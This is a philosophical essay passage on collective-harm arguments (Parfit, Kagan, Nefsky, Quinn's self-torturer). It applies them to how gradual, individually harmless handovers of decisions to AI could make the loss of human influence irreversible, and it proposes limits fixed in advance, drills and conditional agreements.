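Small steps can add up to great harm even if none of them is decisive. Nefsky's *Fairness, Participation and the Real Problem of Collective Harm* discusses the philosopher Derek Parfit's case of the "harmless torturers". A thousand torturers each turn up the dial of an electric-shock machine by one notch. The victim can't feel the difference between neighbouring settings, but the highest setting is excruciating. Each torturer can say that the victim would have been in just as much pain if he hadn't turned the dial. A bank that automates its small loans can similarly say that humans would have had just as much influence if it hadn't.

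Parfit proposed that an act can be wrong because it belongs to a set of acts that together harm people, even if it harms nobody by itself. Nefsky asks why an act that makes no difference should count as part of the set that does the harm.

In *Do I Make a Difference?*, Kagan (2011) argues that some act always makes a difference. He begins with cases in which most acts have no effect but one triggers a large harm. In one, a butcher orders 25 more chickens whenever customers have bought 25. Most purchases change nothing, but each has a 1 in 25 chance of triggering an order for 25 chickens. On average, then, each purchase adds one chicken to the number that farms raise and kill.

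More generally, if *n* people act and one unknown act among them triggers a harm of size *B*, each act carries an expected harm of *B*/*n*. Suppose 10,000 companies can each gain £1 million by handing a certain kind of decision to AI, and one of these handovers will make the loss of human influence permanent. If nobody knows which one, each company takes a 1 in 10,000 chance of causing that loss. The gain doesn't justify the risk if the loss is worse than losing £10 billion, as it surely is. So people can have a reason to hold back at every step without knowing which one is decisive.

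This calculation only works if the companies can't tell how close they are to the trigger. Kagan imagines a light over the butcher's counter that stays green until customers have bought 24 chickens, then turns yellow. Someone who buys a chicken while the light is green causes no extra suffering, and Kagan accepts that his argument gives no reason against buying it. One of the first ten companies to automate may reasonably think that it is too early for its own decision to be the trigger.

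Budolfson (2018), in *The inefficacy objection to consequentialism*, argues against this appeal to expected harm, partly because supply chains contain buffers, as *Nefsky on Tiny Chances and Tiny Differences* (2020) reports. A shopper who knows this may be confident of being far from any trigger, so the average harm per purchase is a poor guide to the effect of one purchase. Societies have buffers too, such as retired staff who could return to work. But automating a bank, unlike buying a chicken, puts pressure on others to do the same, so an early handover can bring the threshold closer by more than one step.

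The order of the acts can also mislead us about which ones made a difference. Gunnemyr explains that if customers buy exactly 25 chickens, every buyer makes a difference, not just the 25th, because the butcher would not have placed the order if any one of them had stayed away. If they buy 26, no single purchase makes a difference. Similarly, if it takes 1,000 handovers to make recovery impossible and exactly 1,000 happen, each one is necessary, and the thousandth stands out only because it is the last chance to stop.

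Kagan argues that Parfit's machine must have a trigger, even though it seems to have none. When asked whether he is in pain, the victim answers no at setting 0 and yes at setting 1,000. If every setting felt the same as the one before, his answer could never change, so at least one notch must change how he feels.

Nefsky replied in an earlier paper that this is just a sorites argument, whose reasoning would also prove that one grain can make a heap. A yes-or-no question also forces the answer to change suddenly, even though the pain may grow smoothly. Kagan had expected the victim to hesitate and hedge before changing his answer, but thought that some answer must still be the first to be less confident than the one before it. Gunnemyr concludes that the concept of pain may have a boundary, as Kagan claims, but that Kagan hasn't shown that the victim can feel when someone crosses it.

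This dispute matters less for recoverability, because people can lose it without feeling anything. If a hospital's last backup generator breaks overnight, the patients have lost their protection against a power cut, even if nobody notices until one happens. Kagan's reason for restraint also still applies if there is no trigger. He suggests that a village fishing in a small lake might catch one fish too many and make the population crash. But each extra fish caught might instead make the population slightly less likely to survive. Either way, catching another fish carries some expected harm. A handover that slightly lowers the chance of recovery also carries expected harm, although this doesn't make any handover a decisive step.

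### When a rival would do it anyway

Suppose recovery becomes impossible once 60 of a country's 100 banks have automated, and 80 are about to do so. If one of the 80 holds back, the other 79 still automate and recovery still becomes impossible. At least 21 banks would have to hold back together to prevent this. The 60th bank to automate takes the first unrecoverable step, but its decision doesn't determine the outcome.

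*When is inefficacy objectionable* (2020) argues that it is pointless to "cooperate" alone when everyone else is certain to cause the harm anyway. It argues that the others are then to blame, and that a moral theory is not at fault for excusing the remaining person. The more troubling cases are "each/we dilemmas", in which every person acts rightly by a theory's standard but the group still produces a bad result. The 80 banks could be in this position, with each correctly predicting that the other 79 will automate.

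A bank that is certain of this has no chance of deciding the outcome, so Kagan's calculation gives it no reason to hold back. Real companies are less certain about their rivals. If a bank thinks there is a 2 per cent chance that exactly 59 others will automate, it has a 2 per cent chance of deciding the outcome, which is a lot when the outcome could be permanent. Holding back can also gain time. If a rival would take the same step six months later, people have six more months to agree on a joint limit.

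The outcome depends mainly on whether at least 21 banks can reach an agreement. They might fail because one bank refuses to sign, or because nobody calls the meeting. In the second case, the best opportunity to prevent the catastrophe could pass without anyone taking a step.

### A decisive step without a try

A try is a deliberate act that relies on an assumption, and whoever makes it has some way to tell whether it succeeded. NASA's last update to Viking 1 had all three features, since the engineers sent it deliberately, assumed it was safe, and learned otherwise when they lost contact.

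The last recoverable step may have none of these features. When the elderly engineer retires, nobody is trying anything or relying on her departure being safe, and the grid works as usual the next morning. Other steps are more like tries. A manager who dismisses a bank's last loan officers makes a decision, and probably assumes that the bank could hire new ones if necessary. That might be true if only her bank needed them, but not if every bank did, because they would all be looking for the same few people. She can't learn from the outcome whether her decision was safe or fatal, because the bank goes on making loans either way.

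Her decision would count as a critical try under Carlsmith's broad definition because it relies on an assumption, but the engineer's retirement would not. To follow Yudkowsky's advice, people need to recognise the moment and check their assumptions beforehand. A proof that some unknown step must be the last recoverable one doesn't help them do either. So even if the argument from a first unrecoverable step is sound, it only gives people a reason to be somewhat careful at every step, as Kagan's calculation also does, and doesn't restore the original warning.

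### One try by a whole civilisation

A defender of the critical try can reply that the try is the whole policy of delegating to AI, which civilisation adopts only once, rather than any single step. This fits Yudkowsky's view that a war can count as one try despite containing many battles. The policy relies on the assumption that people will keep enough influence to change course, and if it failed badly enough, they would eventually find out.

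However, it isn't clear that anyone adopts this policy. Nefsky discusses the philosopher Christopher Kutz's account of joint action, in which people act together when each intends to contribute to a common goal, as when friends build a sandcastle. Kutz recognises that many people can also cause harm without a common goal, as drivers do when they damage the environment. Companies that automate resemble the drivers, because each is just trying to cut its own costs. If they agreed to limit delegation, they would have a common goal, but until then there isn't much of a policy.

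Treating the whole policy as one try also makes the idea very broad. Humanity took up farming, built cities and began burning fossil fuels without being able to start history again if the result was bad. If a try can last for decades and include thousands of corrections, having only one means little more than that history happens once. It is no longer a reason to expect failure, since people can learn a lot during those decades.

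The warning keeps some force if the policy relies on an assumption that smaller trials can't test. A city could let AI run its services for ten years, and if it got stuck, people from other cities could come and help. The whole world can't count on outside help, so success in one city or country wouldn't show that the world could recover. This resembles the gap between safe and dangerous conditions in Yudkowsky's argument. But people can avoid the gap if some countries keep services that humans can run. On this reply, the original warning holds only to the extent that everyone delegates without keeping an alternative.

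### The self-torturer

Somebody who makes every decision alone can still end up with a result he hates. Quinn (1990), in *The puzzle of the self-torturer*, imagines a man who wears a device that passes electric current through his body. It has 1,001 settings, numbered 0 to 1,000, and he can't feel the difference between neighbouring ones. Once a week he can try them all before going back to his own setting and deciding whether to move up by one. Each increase earns him $10,000, but he can never permanently move down.

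At every setting he prefers the next one, which gives him another $10,000 and no increase in pain that he can notice. If he always follows this preference, he ends up with $10 million and in agony, and would gladly return the money to go back to 0. He prefers each setting to the one before it, but he also prefers 0 to 1,000. On orthodox theories of rational choice, preferences shouldn't be circular like this, as The Varsity's *What's a self-torturer to do?* (2009) notes in its report on a talk by the philosopher Sergio Tenenbaum. But Quinn thought most people resemble the self-torturer in some way. Futility Closet's *The Puzzle of the Self-Torturer* (2013) quotes his comparison with someone who enjoys one more bite of food that won't make him look fatter, although very many bites will.

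The self-torturer is better placed than a society that delegates to AI. He can try setting 700 on a test day and then go back, whereas a country can't automate 70 per cent of its government for a day to learn what decades of it would be like. He also gets both the money and the pain, whereas a company that automates keeps most of the profit while everyone shares the loss of influence.

His case shows that a step can be irreversible without being decisive. He can't undo any of his moves, but the first fifty do him little harm, and after them he can still avoid agony by stopping. He needs to stop in time, which he can do at many different settings, so it would be strange to advise him to get his first move right.

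Quinn's remedy is for the self-torturer to choose an acceptable stopping point in advance and keep to it. He might choose setting 150, where he would have $1.5 million and perhaps some mild discomfort. When he gets there, though, he will still prefer 151. As *The Real Puzzle of the Self-Torturer* explains, the prevailing theory of instrumental rationality doesn't allow someone to give up something he prefers, all things considered, and could still get. Under that theory, he can't rationally stop at any setting below 1,000.

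Rejecting this theory seems more reasonable than accepting that he must go all the way to 1,000. In *What's a rational self-torturer to do?*, Portmore grants that moving up always satisfies the man's preferences better than staying put, but denies that he always ought to do it. Among other approaches, White (2015) considers in *The Problem of Self-Torture* when it is rational to revise an earlier intention. The self-torturer knew when he made his plan that 151 would look attractive from 150, so he learns nothing new when he gets there. If doctors discovered a treatment that halved the pain, he would have a much better reason to reconsider.

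### Limits fixed in advance

Companies and governments could also choose their stopping points in advance. Suppose a country has 100 regional power grids, and its government requires each region to keep a team that has run the grid by hand for a full day in the past year, with exceptions for up to 20 regions. The 21st region could then no longer dismiss its team just to save money. It would have to ask for permission, and officials would have to decide whether to raise the limit.

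The officials can be asked to write down why they think it is safe. They might assume, for instance, that teams from neighbouring regions could take over in an emergency, which they can test with a drill before the region dismisses anyone. The limit thus turns an ordinary saving into something like a try, because particular people make it, rely on an assumption and can find out if they were wrong. This happens before the real point of no return, if there is one, so they can survive being wrong.

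The theories of vagueness can help people decide where to set the limit. If an exact boundary exists but nobody can know where it is, people should leave a margin before the place where it might be. If the boundary depends on the definition of recovery, they can stop while recovery is still possible on every reasonable definition, which in the earlier example meant stopping at step 400. If recoverability comes in degrees, they can choose the lowest level they will accept.

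None of this determines how large the margin should be. A limit of 20 regions might waste a great deal of money every year if the country could safely automate 80 without keeping their manual teams, but it would come too late if recovery becomes impossible at 15. People would have to set the limit with little evidence and adjust it as they learned more from the drills. Performance in the drills is only a proxy for coping with a real emergency, and a region could do well by practising specifically for them.

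An exact limit is also easy to challenge, since nobody can show that 21 exceptions are dangerous if 20 are safe. If the officials accept this argument once, they may accept it again for 22 and 23, raising the limit one harmless-looking step at a time. Many useful rules have somewhat arbitrary limits. People don't suddenly become fit to vote when they turn 18, but a fixed voting age still works better than arguing about each voter.

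Officials can also guard against this drift by comparing each proposal with conditions when the rule began, not just last year's. Kagan suggests something similar for pain. A victim who can't tell settings 66 and 67 apart by comparing them directly might notice that only 67 feels different from 0. Likewise, if a team takes 3 hours to restore power this year, the change looks trivial compared with last year's 2.9 hours, but much worse compared with the one hour it took when the rule began.

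Competition makes limits harder to keep. The self-torturer has to resist only his own temptation, while a company that stops at its limit may lose customers to one that doesn't. Anthropic's decision to drop its promise to pause if it lacked adequate safeguards shows how easily a company can change a limit it set for itself. Companies could make their promises conditional instead. Each of the 80 banks in the earlier example could promise to hold back if at least 20 others did the same. The promises would take effect only if enough banks made them to keep the total below 60, so no bank would give up its profits for nothing.

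Even so, each bank would rather let 21 others make the sacrifice, so too few might sign. A law could bind all the banks in one country but not their foreign competitors, and governments would need a treaty to solve the same problem among themselves. They would also need inspectors who could tell whether companies were keeping to the limit. If a regulator handed its inspections to AI and lost the staff who could check them, the limit might remain in law with no one able to enforce it.
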